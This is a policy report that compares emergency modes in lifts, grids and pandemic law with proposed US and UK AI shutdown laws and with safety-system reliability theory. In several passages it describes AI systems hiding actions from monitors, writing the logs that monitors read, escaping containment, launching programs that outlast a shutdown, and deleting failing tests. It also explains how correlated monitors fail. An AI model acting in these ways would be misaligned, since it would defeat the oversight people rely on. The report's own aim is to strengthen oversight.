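# Emergency modes in critical infrastructure and what their record shows about a shutdown or restriction mode for AI systems

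## What an emergency mode is and how it can fail

An emergency mode is a state of reduced operation that a system enters when someone detects or declares danger. Designers or lawmakers specify it in advance. Power grids, reactors, spacecraft and air traffic systems have such modes, as does public health law, and many office buildings have a simpler version. In 2026 several American politicians proposed one for AI systems, usually calling it a "kill switch".

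*Earthquake Countermeasures and Services for Elevators*, by Tsuji and Kikuchi of Hitachi Building Systems, describes the seismic mode of the lifts their company installs in Japan. When shaking reaches "5 lower" on Japan's seismic scale, which runs up to 7, the lift enters this mode and stops at the nearest floor, where the passengers get out. After a preset time, the lift runs a diagnostic on itself and returns to service temporarily if it finds no trouble. It returns to full service only after an engineer has inspected it.

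That sequence contains the four parts of any emergency mode. The *trigger* is the measurement, event or judgement that switches the mode on, here the strength of the shaking. The *authority to activate* is the power to act on the trigger. The lift's controller holds it, though arguably the engineers who wrote the rule used it years earlier. The *restricted state* is what the lift may and may not do while the mode is on. The *return* is the set of conditions and steps that restore normal operation, here the wait, the self-test and the inspection. The *restrained party* is whatever or whoever the mode limits, which may be a machine, a firm, a person or an AI system.

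Each part can take a lot of drafting. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' elevator code, ASME (2007), has a fire mode that sends every affected lift to a set floor. Only a keyed switch or fire detectors in listed places may start it. The mode disables the call buttons and the stop switch inside the car, so a passenger cannot override the recall. To end it, someone must turn the key to "reset" and then to "off", which works only if no detector is still signalling fire. If the power fails and comes back, the lift is still under recall. That rule is easy to overlook, and it matters for software because a restart often erases the machine's previous state.

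*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute NIST, gives a more general definition. Its entry for "safe mode" is a single sentence with two blanks, one for the conditions that start the mode and one for the restrictions that then apply. The entry does not specify who may activate the mode or how it ends, so an organisation could fill in both blanks and still have no rule for switching the mode off. Recovery to a known state is covered in a separate entry.

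### Three failures, and why they trade against each other

A *false activation* happens when the mode switches on without a danger that warrants it. A *failure to activate* happens when the danger is real but the mode stays off or comes on too late. An *overlong activation* happens when the mode stays on after the reason for it has passed.

After an earthquake struck northwestern Chiba, next to Tokyo, in 2005, many of Japan's lifts stayed in emergency mode too long. Tsuji and Kikuchi report that about 64,000 lifts stopped for long periods, with 78 cases of trapped passengers. Conventional lifts of the time locked themselves after stopping, and an engineer had to inspect and reset each one, as *The Japan Times* explained in *Self-healing elevators up and running* (2005). The trigger and the restricted state mostly worked as designed, but the return to service was weak because there were enough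 engineers to handle scattered faults but too few for a whole region stopping at once. Mitsubishi Electric responded with a lift that waits eight minutes, makes slow test runs for 20 minutes and then returns itself to service if it finds no problem.

But a self-test can miss damage that an engineer would have caught, and a mode that ends while the danger lasts amounts to a failure to activate. Hitachi's temporary return to service before the inspection looks like a compromise between relying on the self-test and waiting for an engineer.

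Better numbers exist for the trade-off between false activation and failure to activate. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) considers a perfect warning system that knows the size and extent of every earthquake the moment it begins. Even this system makes mistakes, because the shaking at any spot typically varies by a factor of two around the best prediction. The paper simulates ten million earthquakes for a user who suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than a fifth of gravity, and varies how sure the user has to be before acting.

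| User acts when the chance of damaging shaking is at least | Share of alerts that are false | Share of damaging earthquakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 98% |
| 50% | 31% | 72% |
| 10% | 70% | 27% |

No row has both few misses and few false alarms. There are many misses because small earthquakes are so common that even the tiny fraction that shake harder than expected adds up to a large number. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better prediction.

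Which row to choose depends on what the errors cost. At the 10% setting, only three alerts in ten are correct, so the user takes the precaution about 3.3 times for every damaging earthquake caught. The setting is therefore worthwhile if the damage would cost more than about 3.3 times as much as the precaution. Getting under a desk easily meets that condition, but an emergency reactor shutdown, which Minson and colleagues put at more than $250 million, may well not. They found that a user whose damage would cost a hundred times as much as the precaution avoided 80% of losses by acting at a 5% chance, compared with 28% at a 50% chance, even though 79% of the alerts at the 5% threshold were false.

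All of this depends on a long catalogue of real earthquakes. There is no comparable catalogue of AI emergencies, so anyone who sets such a threshold for AI today is guessing at the probabilities and likely at the losses as well.

### Who switches the mode on, and how far it goes

Activation can be automatic or ordered by a person. Earthquake warning has to be automatic, since nobody has time to approve an alert before the shaking arrives. *An Engineering Application of Earthquake Early Warning* (2015) proposes a controller for lifts that get between a few seconds and a few tens of seconds of warning. The controller compares the expected costs and benefits of stopping the lift, given how uncertain the warning is and how much time remains. With pandemic restrictions, an official reviews the evidence and issues an order. Many systems allow both kinds of activation. In its *Elevator Recall and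 Fire Alarm Interface Requirements/Firefighter Emergency Operations (FEO)* (2019), the Orange County Fire Authority in California requires that smoke detectors recall a lift automatically and that firefighters can also recall it with a key.

An automatic mode responds only to what its sensors measure. A person deciding whether to trigger a mode can consider things that no sensor picks up, but is slower, and other people can talk that person out of triggering it. This vulnerability to persuasion will matter a good deal for AI.

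The fire lift is also an example of *graduated response*, a series of increasingly severe restrictions in place of a single off switch. First, recall takes the lift out of public use. Firefighters can then operate it from inside with a key. If smoke reaches the shaft or the machine room, a lamp in the car flashes to signal that they should get out and stop using the lift. If detectors there sense heat, they cut the power. Only this last step is a full shutdown, and the earlier ones keep the lift available for as long as it is reasonably safe.

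### Systems that are safe when stopped, and systems that are not

In late nineteenth-century railway signalling, a broken wire or failed relay (an electrically operated switch) made the signal show "stop", according to IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems*. Under this principle, which engineers call "de-energise to safe", a loss of power automatically puts the system in its safe state. The principle works for railways, which are a relatively easy case, because a train stopped at a red signal is usually out of danger.

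According to *Fail to Safe*, a guide to contingency planning for air traffic services, the first task when a control unit starts to fail is to handle the aircraft already in its airspace safely, with whatever equipment still works. An emergency mode for air traffic control therefore has to keep part of the system running until those aircraft have landed or come under another unit's control.

A lift is an intermediate case between the train and the aircraft. It can stop safely at a floor with the doors open, but not between floors with people inside. Reaching a floor takes electricity, so Japan revised its building rules in 2009 to require back-up power for lifts. The choice of floor also depends on where the fire is. Under the ASME code, the lift goes to a different floor if the first fire detector to go off is on the usual recall floor.

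### Why the way back needs a stricter test

If a mode switches on when a measurement rises above 100 and off when it drops below 100, a reading that wobbles between 98 and 102 will switch it on and off repeatedly. The usual fix is to set the "off" threshold well below the "on" threshold. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and household thermostats use it too.

*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, March 2020) modelled restrictions of this type for Great Britain. In the model, social distancing and school closures began when intensive care units diagnosed more than 100 new COVID-19 cases in a week, and stopped when the count fell below 50. Apart from noise, the gap is needed here because the restrictions themselves push the count down. A count of 95 during a lockdown shows that the lockdown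 is working, but it is little evidence of what would happen without it.

In the model, fewer people died when the gap between the "on" and "off" thresholds was wider. With an "on" threshold of 400 cases, the strictest set of measures and a fairly infectious virus, about 51,000 people died over two years if restrictions ended at 300 cases, and about 39,000 if they ended at 100. Each spell of restriction lasted longer under the lower "off" threshold, but the share of the two years under restriction did not change, which suggests that the wider gap led to fewer spells.

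A return rule can also be made stricter by requiring a different kind of evidence, such as the engineer's inspection of the lift. This may suit AI better than a lower numerical threshold, because a week without harm is very little evidence that an AI system is safe if it was disconnected from everything and had no opportunity to cause harm.

### What "stopping" an AI system could mean

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. It is a very large file of numbers that the developer produces by training on enormous amounts of text and other data. The file does nothing on its own. To run it, a company loads copies onto specialised chips in data centres, which often belong to another company. A user's request travels over the internet to one of these copies, which computes a reply. Businesses connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface,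 or API. A model can also work as an agent, using additional software called a harness to run programs, browse websites and send messages, sometimes for hours without a person approving each step. Some developers publish the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

So there are several different things one could switch off.

| Action | Who can usually take it | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
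| End a session | The user, or the company running the service | All other sessions, plus any program the session has already started elsewhere |
| Block a user | The company that sells access | Service to everyone else |
| Withdraw a model | The developer, and any cloud firm that hosts it | Other models, and any copies outside these firms' control |
| Cut power to chips or a data centre | The data centre's operator | Copies at other sites |

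*AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and co-authors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines these options in more detail. It sorts the measures by level, from the hardware up to the software and networks through which a model acts. Measures at each level can be narrow or broad. An operator can, for example, disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. The organisation that controls a measure may not be the one that built the model. A malicious customer of a commercial service is fairly easy to stop, because the provider can cut off that customer's access. An agent that has escaped its contained environment without its operator noticing may require several broad measures at once, and coordination between the firms that control them. Whoever gives the order needs to know where the incident originates, which measure would halt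 it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.

Whether it is safe to stop an AI system depends on what it is doing. A chat about recipes can end at any moment, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records from one database to another may be unsafe, as with the aircraft. NIST tells organisations to consider whether keeping a system running during an incident conflicts with the ability to disable it automatically.

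### The question for AI

Most older emergency modes assume what engineers call independence, meaning that the restrained party cannot alter the sensors, the decision or the mechanism that restrains it. For example, when a power line carries too much current it heats up, and a protective relay can disconnect it without any interference from the line. A capable AI system might be able to influence the decision to restrict it, hide signs of a problem or get around the restriction. It produces text that its operators read, and it may write the logs or summaries they use to judge whether anything is wrong. If it works as an agent, it may also have access to the computers that monitor it. The question is how much of the record of older emergency modes still applies when independence is in doubt.

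Operating records from reactors, relays and spacecraft can show how often an emergency mode activates when it shouldn't or fails to activate when it should. These modes restrain physical processes, which have no stake in the outcome, so their performance is probably the best one could hope for with AI. Official investigations of blackouts and airspace closures explain causes in much more detail, but they mostly cover events that went badly, so they are a poor guide to how often things go well. Pandemic law provides the most evidence about returning to normal, and the people it restricted could try to influence the outcome by voting, lobbying and suing.

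Cases in which a restricted firm or person influenced the measurement that triggered the restriction are a closer comparison still. They show what happens to an emergency mode when the measurement isn't independent of the party being restricted, though only for people and the firms they run. Interruptions of actual AI services show who can stop which services, how quickly, and who else loses service. Formal models can be used to prove that a system with certain goals would have a reason to interfere with its own off switch, but not that any existing system has such goals. Experiments can directly measure whether an AI system changes the minds of people who must decide about shutting it down, though usually with much less at stake than in a real emergency.

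## What the proposals for AI shutdown and restriction say

Laws and bills about stopping AI systems predate the 2026 proposals, but they mostly left the decision to stop a system with the company. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to state in their own safety protocols when they would do so. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law the same year, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar.

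In 2026, legislators in Washington and London proposed giving their governments the authority to shut down AI systems. A minister could then order a shutdown even if the company opposed it.

### The American bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems. It would also allow the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, to order companies to use that ability.

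The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to outsiders and, together with its affiliates, earn at least $500 million a year from it. The bill would therefore not cover a company that kept its only large model for internal use or a start-up with few customers, however capable their models were. The department would have to update both definitions every year, so it could probably close such gaps by rule.

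The bill would require companies to be able to stop the model from computing replies, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The bill also lists milder measures, including throttling (slowing the model or giving it less computing power), disabling one capability, and moving dependent systems to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The department must consider requiring these when it writes its rules, but it doesn't have to require them. An emergency order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but a Secretary who wanted a hospital's software to fall back on last year's model might find that the company had never built a way to do it.

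To issue an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these would count:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
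- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the item about deaths and damage requires any harm. The loss-of-control item is very broad. An agent told to make a program pass its tests may delete the failing tests instead, which on a literal reading counts as pursuing an unintended goal. The company would have to report this, though the Secretary would not have to act on it. If companies took the definition literally, they could file so many trivial reports that the department missed the serious ones.

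The reports may also come late, because a company has 15 days from when it becomes aware of an incident. The British cybersecurity bill discussed below sets 24 hours for a first notice of a cyber incident and 72 hours for a fuller report, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of UK parliamentary debates. An emergency order doesn't have to wait for the company's report, but often only the company will know that anything has happened. This gives the company that would be restricted a good deal of control over when an order can be issued.

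Once the Secretary issues an order, the company must preserve the model file and its operating data, notify users and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance by audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as denied. A company that petitioned at the last moment could spend a week with its product switched off and never get a reason. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

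Defying an order can cost a company up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company right at the revenue threshold would owe a year's income from the system in 25 days. But the bill forgives a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would spare a company the fine if its shutdown mechanism did not work when the order arrived, which is the failure a kill switch law exists to prevent. The bill requires no drills, so a company might not discover such a defect until an emergency.

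### The British clause

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a comparable power for Britain. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have added his clause to a bill about the networks that essential services rely on. The clause would have allowed ministers to create the power through regulations. The amendment had 11 co-sponsors, of whom seven were Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. Computer Weekly reported that the campaign group Control AI also backed it.

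Under NC12, the Secretary of State needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that a network or information system of the kind the bill protects is compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it has a reasonable likelihood of leading to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. The test is the same whether the AI system acted by itself or a person used it to attack.

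The British clause, NC12, therefore requires a greater danger than the American bill but less proof. Each would cover some cases that the other would not. If a model helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, NC12 would not apply, because nobody had compromised a network. The American bill might apply, but under its item on harm, only after ten people had died or economic damage had reached $100 million. If a company caught its model hiding its actions from a monitor, the Secretary of Homeland Security could act at once, but the British minister could not act until there was both a compromised network and a catastrophic risk.

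The only emergency restriction that NC12 names is shutting down an AI system or an entire data centre. If an operator broke the rules, officials could also take "any other action necessary to control the risk", which might include something milder. Shutting down a data centre could be very disruptive, since many run software for customers unconnected to the AI system.

Within seven days of giving a direction, the minister would have to send Parliament a report and try to arrange a debate in each House. The clause gives neither House a vote to end the shutdown. According to Hansard, Sobel told the Commons that any operator that received a direction could immediately ask the High Court for relief, but the text grants this right only when officials step in because they suspect the operator of an offence, such as failing to install the required equipment. An operator that obeyed the direction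 would have no such express right, though it could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review.

In August, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled a revised version in the House of Lords, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). His version extends the duties from data centres to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, and adds prison terms of up to two years. Adding the penalties shifted the numbering, so the subsection on going to court now mistakenly refers to the penalties instead of the officials' powers.

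| | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 | Lords version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that publicly available AI contributed to a network compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | The same, but the AI only has to be running in a data centre |
| Authority | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of State | Secretary of State |
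| Restricted state | Any proportionate action, from suspending one account to full shutdown | Shutdown of an AI system or a data centre | Shutdown of a widely deployed AI system or a data centre |
| Return | No expiry date and no test | The data centre reports the incident and acts to prevent another | The same, and AI companies must do so too |

### How the restriction would end

The US House of Representatives bill, as Lieu introduced it, sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so an order would last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down. A company could argue that a restriction is no longer proportionate once the incident is over, but the 48 hours for asking the Secretary to reconsider would usually have run out long before then, and a court would probably look at whether the order was justified when the Secretary issued it. If an order lapsed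 after two weeks unless the Secretary renewed it, someone would at least have to look at the evidence again.

NC12 is better on this point because a data centre would have to report on the incident and put measures in place to prevent a recurrence before it could resume operations. Like the engineer's inspection of a Japanese lift after an earthquake, this requires new evidence rather than relying on a week without another incident. The regulations would have to specify who judges whether the measures are good enough.

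That judgement could be hard if a model pursued a goal nobody gave it, because the developer may not know why it did so and may have no fix that it can show to be reliable. The official would then have to choose between keeping the system off indefinitely and accepting a fix that might not work. A break-in with a stolen password is easier to resolve, because the operator can change the password and show that the old one no longer works. NC12 has no restart rule for cases where the minister shuts down a single AI system but leaves the data centre running. The Lords version covers that case by applying the same duties to AI companies.

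### An incident that begins inside a test

Suppose a company is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The test network is meant to be cut off from the internet, but someone has left it connected, and the model breaks into a real hospital's computers.

The American bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as taking place in a controlled environment. The department could argue that an environment with an open internet connection was not controlled. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". The company could reply that a planned hacking test is an obvious example, and it isn't clear who would win.

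Some exclusion is reasonable, because companies deliberately provoke their models into misbehaving, and a law that counted every instance they provoked as an incident would discourage thorough testing. But this exclusion depends on what the company was doing at the time, not on where the effects occurred, which is what matters to the hospital. If the bill excluded only behaviour whose effects stayed inside the test, it would still protect testers and would also cover the hospital.

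NC12 makes no exception for tests, but it would not cover this case either. It applies only to AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, which it defines as systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model is available to neither group. The minister could not shut down the data centre instead, because the definition of an emergency uses the same phrase.

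The Lords version does better because its definition of an emergency includes an AI system that is merely "operating from data centres", so the break-in could qualify if the risk were catastrophic. But the power to shut down an AI system still covers only systems deployed on a substantial scale, so the minister would have to switch off the whole data centre to stop the unreleased model.

### Concealment that nobody notices

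Under the American bill, a system that hides something from its monitors causes a covered incident, even if no harm follows. But the incident can act as a trigger only if the system fails to hide what it did or someone finds out later in another way, such as through a victim's complaint.

The item is still useful, because one discovered attempt is evidence of others. If a company's monitors catch one attempt in ten, each attempt they catch suggests about nine they missed. A Secretary who could act on the first discovery would not have to wait for a disaster. However, nobody knows the real catch rate, and it probably falls as systems become more capable. The attempts that are caught will also tend to be the clumsy ones, so they may make the system look less capable than it is.

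The bill does not require a company to monitor its systems, and the company must report an incident only once it becomes aware of it. This discourages monitoring, because a company that watches its systems closely will find more concealment, file more reports and run a higher risk of an order than a competitor that barely looks. The department might offset this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring in its rules, although the bill's list of what the rules must cover does not include it.

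It is also unclear what counts as concealment. An agent that leaves a step out of its summary may be hiding the step or just being brief. The bill refers to concealing an "intention", which would be hard to establish from operating records even if they were complete.

The bill treats interference with monitoring or shutdown as an incident, but it does not require companies to make those mechanisms independent of the AI system, so that the system cannot reach them. A company could comply even if the model wrote the logs that its staff use to look for concealment. Similarly, NC12 requires "technical infrastructure" for carrying out a shutdown but does not require it to be separate from the AI it is meant to stop. The detailed rules in both countries could add such a condition, and it would arguably be the most important one in them.

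### What an order would reach

Feldgoise and colleagues use a scale that runs from hardware up to software and networks. NC12's power over data centres belongs near the hardware end. The American bill mostly concerns the company's service, since it deals with users, accounts and the computing of replies. Neither text has a specific measure for anything an agent has already started elsewhere.

If an agent has rented a server from another company and started a program on it, the developer could shut down the model, confirm this to the Secretary and pass the audit while the program kept running. The Secretary may order any proportionate action, so an order could in principle cover the rented server too. But the developer might not control that server, and the bill might not cover the company that owns it.

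A similar problem arises when a developer has published its model file. The developer can stop its own copies, but an order to the developer does not affect copies that other people have downloaded. The bill directs the department, when it updates its definitions, to consider how companies make their models available. This suggests that the drafters saw the problem, though they did not propose a solution.

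### The objections, and the fate of the British clause

The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June 2026. Sobel argued that someone whose first concern is national security and the public interest should decide whether to shut down a data centre. Sobel also argued that complying would cost little because the requirement would affect only a handful of data centres, some of which already had the equipment. Sobel cited the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which gives British ministers broad emergency powers, as a precedent. Sobel did not ask for a vote.

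The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the bill already contained a suitable power. The government could direct a regulated organisation to act if a compromise of its network, or the threat of one, created a risk to national security. Hansard records his example of requiring an organisation "to cease using and isolate an AI model".

That power can be used sooner than Sobel's, since a threat is enough. But it applies to a different party. A direction to a hospital or a water company restrains one user of the model, which keeps running for everyone else. The government could direct the AI company itself only if the bill regulates AI companies. This was still unclear two months later, when Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included chatbots.

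In September, the government gave a different reason for opposing the idea. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) carries the BBC's account, in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also doubts that the switch would protect anyone in Britain. He expects superintelligent systems built in the United States to overwhelm the country anyway.

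This objection is strong if the danger comes from abroad, because switching off a British data centre does little to stop a model attacking British networks from Texas. It is much weaker if British services themselves use the dangerous model. If a grid operator's software relied on a model that began to issue dangerous commands, cutting off the model in Britain would help, whatever was running in other countries. Narayan assumed this in the example given in June.

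ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Clement-Jones defended the Lords version as a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure. The article adds that British firms need to depend less on foreign technology. The American bill gives them another reason to do so, because if the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down an American model, British businesses that used it would lose it too. The company would have to notify them as far as practicable, but only the company would have the right to ask for reconsideration.

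A shutdown mechanism could also become a target for attackers. In the June debate, the Labour MP Matt Western described how Norway and Denmark had discovered that hundreds of buses imported from China contained kill switches, which could have disabled the two countries' public transport. Western was not arguing against NC12, but a shutdown mechanism for AI raises a similar concern. If hospitals and banks come to rely on an AI service, anyone who can send it a convincing shutdown order can disrupt all of them at once, which this report would class as a deliberate false activation.

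Supporters can fairly reply that AI companies can already switch off their own services, but a law would add a way for someone outside the company to trigger a shutdown. NC12 partly addresses this by requiring secure communication channels and regular exercises. The American bill requires neither, and it would require companies to carry out an order "as soon as practicable" or face very large fines. A company that received a forged order would have a strong motive to comply before checking it, and would probably learn of the forgery when it wrote to the Secretary to confirm the shutdown.

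Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that British ministers would not support Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligence but were exploring narrower action on national security risks. On 19 October they tabled their own amendment to the cybersecurity bill. It is meant to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details to follow in later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

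In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticised what appears to be the same amendment for giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. In *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, Martin (2026) reported that the bill was still before Parliament in mid-November, with a major vote due on the 24th.

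Powers to inspect and test could give a government evidence that did not come from the company it might have to restrain, though they cannot stop a system in an emergency. Both the American bill and NC12 are weak on independent evidence of this kind. Its usefulness depends partly on whether a model behaves the same way when inspectors test it as it does at other times.

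## The engineering theory of false trips and missed trips

Refineries, chemical plants and oil platforms have automatic emergency modes that shut down part of the plant when a measurement becomes dangerous. Engineers have fairly simple formulas for how often such a mode will fail to activate and how often it will activate for no reason. The formulas show how much a second or third monitor helps, and how quickly the benefit disappears if the monitors tend to fail together, which is the main worry with AI.

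### How a safety system works and why it is separate

Engineers call the equipment behind such a mode a safety instrumented system. It consists of sensors, a "logic solver" that determines from their readings whether action is needed, and a "final element", often a valve, that carries out the action. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a system that protects against excess pressure. If at least two of its three sensors read 48 bar, the logic solver closes two valves, either of which can stop the flow on its own.

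The plant also has an ordinary control system, which keeps the pressure at the right level. The safety system is needed when ordinary control fails, so the two should not fail for the same reason. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a general standard for safety systems, IEC 61508, and a version for the process industries, IEC 61511. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) required an ordinary control system that did not meet the standard to be "separate and independent", so that it could not compromise the safety system.

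Where one system performs both ordinary and safety functions, IEC asks that neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to the ordinary software be able to cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. By that test, an AI agent that could disable its monitor by editing another program would not be independent of the monitor, even if it never made the edit.

Under the same edition, the safety system must normally stay tripped until someone resets it, and a person must be able to trip it by a route that bypasses the logic solver, such as an emergency button. Engineers who count ordinary control as a safeguard must assume that it reduces risk by a factor of less than ten, and IEC points out that a fault in ordinary control may have started the emergency. By the same reasoning, a developer should not rely heavily on an AI system's good behaviour as protection against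 that system.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) gives further reasons to separate control and safety systems. For example, engineers change control software far more often than safety software, and separation keeps those changes away from the safety system. The guide also describes how separation has decreased. Older plants often had an "air gap" between the two systems. Newer designs put them on one network, then let engineers program both from one workstation, and in a few cases run both on the same processor. As integration increases, cybersecurity risks grow and independence becomes harder to demonstrate.

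### Missed trips

The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the safety system does nothing when the danger is real. Many of the faults that cause this failure are hidden. A valve that has stuck open looks like a working one until someone tries to close it, so engineers test the equipment at regular intervals.

Suppose a sensor develops a hidden dangerous fault at a rate of 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years, and engineers test it every year and repair what they find. The chance that the sensor is broken rises from zero just after a test to about 0.02 just before the next, so it averages 0.01 over the year. This average is the probability of failure on demand. In general it is λT/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous faults and T is the time between tests.

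In one-out-of-two voting, the system has two sensors, and either one can trip it. The system fails only if both sensors are broken. At time t after a test, the chance of that is (λt)², and the average over the interval is (λT)²/3, or about 0.00013. Squaring the single-sensor average of 0.01 would give 0.0001, which is too low because both sensors are least reliable at the same time, just before the next test.

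In two-out-of-three voting, the system trips when any two of three sensors detect danger, so it fails if any two are broken. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of failure is three times as high as for a single pair, or 0.0004.

### False trips

The *spurious trip rate* is the number of times a year that the system activates when there is no danger. If each sensor gives a false danger signal 0.01 times a year, one-out-of-two voting doubles the rate to 0.02, because either sensor can shut the plant down by mistake. With two-out-of-three voting, a mistaken shutdown requires two false signals at once. The calculations are in PTQ (2024), a refining trade magazine, which warns that its formulas are for comparing arrangements, not for designing real systems.

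| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.00013 | 0.02 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

Both two-sensor arrangements reduce one kind of error but increase the other, as moving the threshold for an earthquake alert does. Three sensors with two-out-of-three voting make fewer errors of both kinds than a single sensor, because the third sensor adds information.

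False trips can reduce safety as well as production. Ye explains that operators who stop trusting a safety system may bypass it, sometimes permanently, so frequent false trips can lead to a missed trip. Each restart also gives people another chance to make a mistake. IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to set a maximum spurious trip rate, but Ye says that safety engineers often ignore it.

### When sensors fail together

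These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently, but one cause can disable several at once. The same technician may miscalibrate all three sensors, or the same dirt may clog them. Engineers usually model this with the *beta factor* (β), the share of a sensor's failures that hit all the sensors together.

If β is 10%, shared failures add 0.001, which is 10% of the single-sensor figure and more than seven times the 0.00013 calculated without them for one-out-of-two voting. The same thing happens with false trips under two-out-of-three voting.

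| Share of failures in common (β) | Failure on demand, one-out-of-two | Failure on demand, two-out-of-three | False trips a year, two-out-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00013 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the last row, redundancy has no benefit because the three sensors always fail together. Britain's air traffic system came close to this in August 2023, when the main flight-plan computer and its backup both stopped while processing the same flight plan.

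With β at 10%, even a hundred sensors would leave a failure probability of at least 0.001. To get below that, engineers have to make the sensors less likely to fail from a shared cause, for instance by using different designs or having different people maintain them.

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of β as 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher if components share their environment, design or maintenance. Values in real plants may be higher. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%, and concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. The installations differed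 a lot, and some had no shared failures for certain types of equipment.

### Monitors that one AI system could mislead

Suppose a company has three AI models monitor an agent and uses two-out-of-three voting, so that the agent is shut down if two of them raise an alarm. If all three read a log that the agent writes, the agent can hide something from all of them by leaving it out. For that kind of failure, β is close to 100%, even if the monitors come from three different companies. At least one monitor needs evidence that the agent cannot alter, such as traffic records from network equipment outside its control.

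Monitors with good evidence can still make the same mistakes as each other. Knight and Leveson found this problem in ordinary software in 1986. They had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They ran 48 programs on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

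Majority voting still reduced the average number of inputs that caused a failure by about two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than two-thirds of the possible groups had no failures. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group of three would have been less than one, a reduction of more than 99%.

AI models that judge text also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models' answers carried about as much information as those of two independent models. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

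Other studies are a little more encouraging. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check product data for online shops. Its 21 judge configurations were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. Adding a model from a different family helped more than giving the same model a new prompt.

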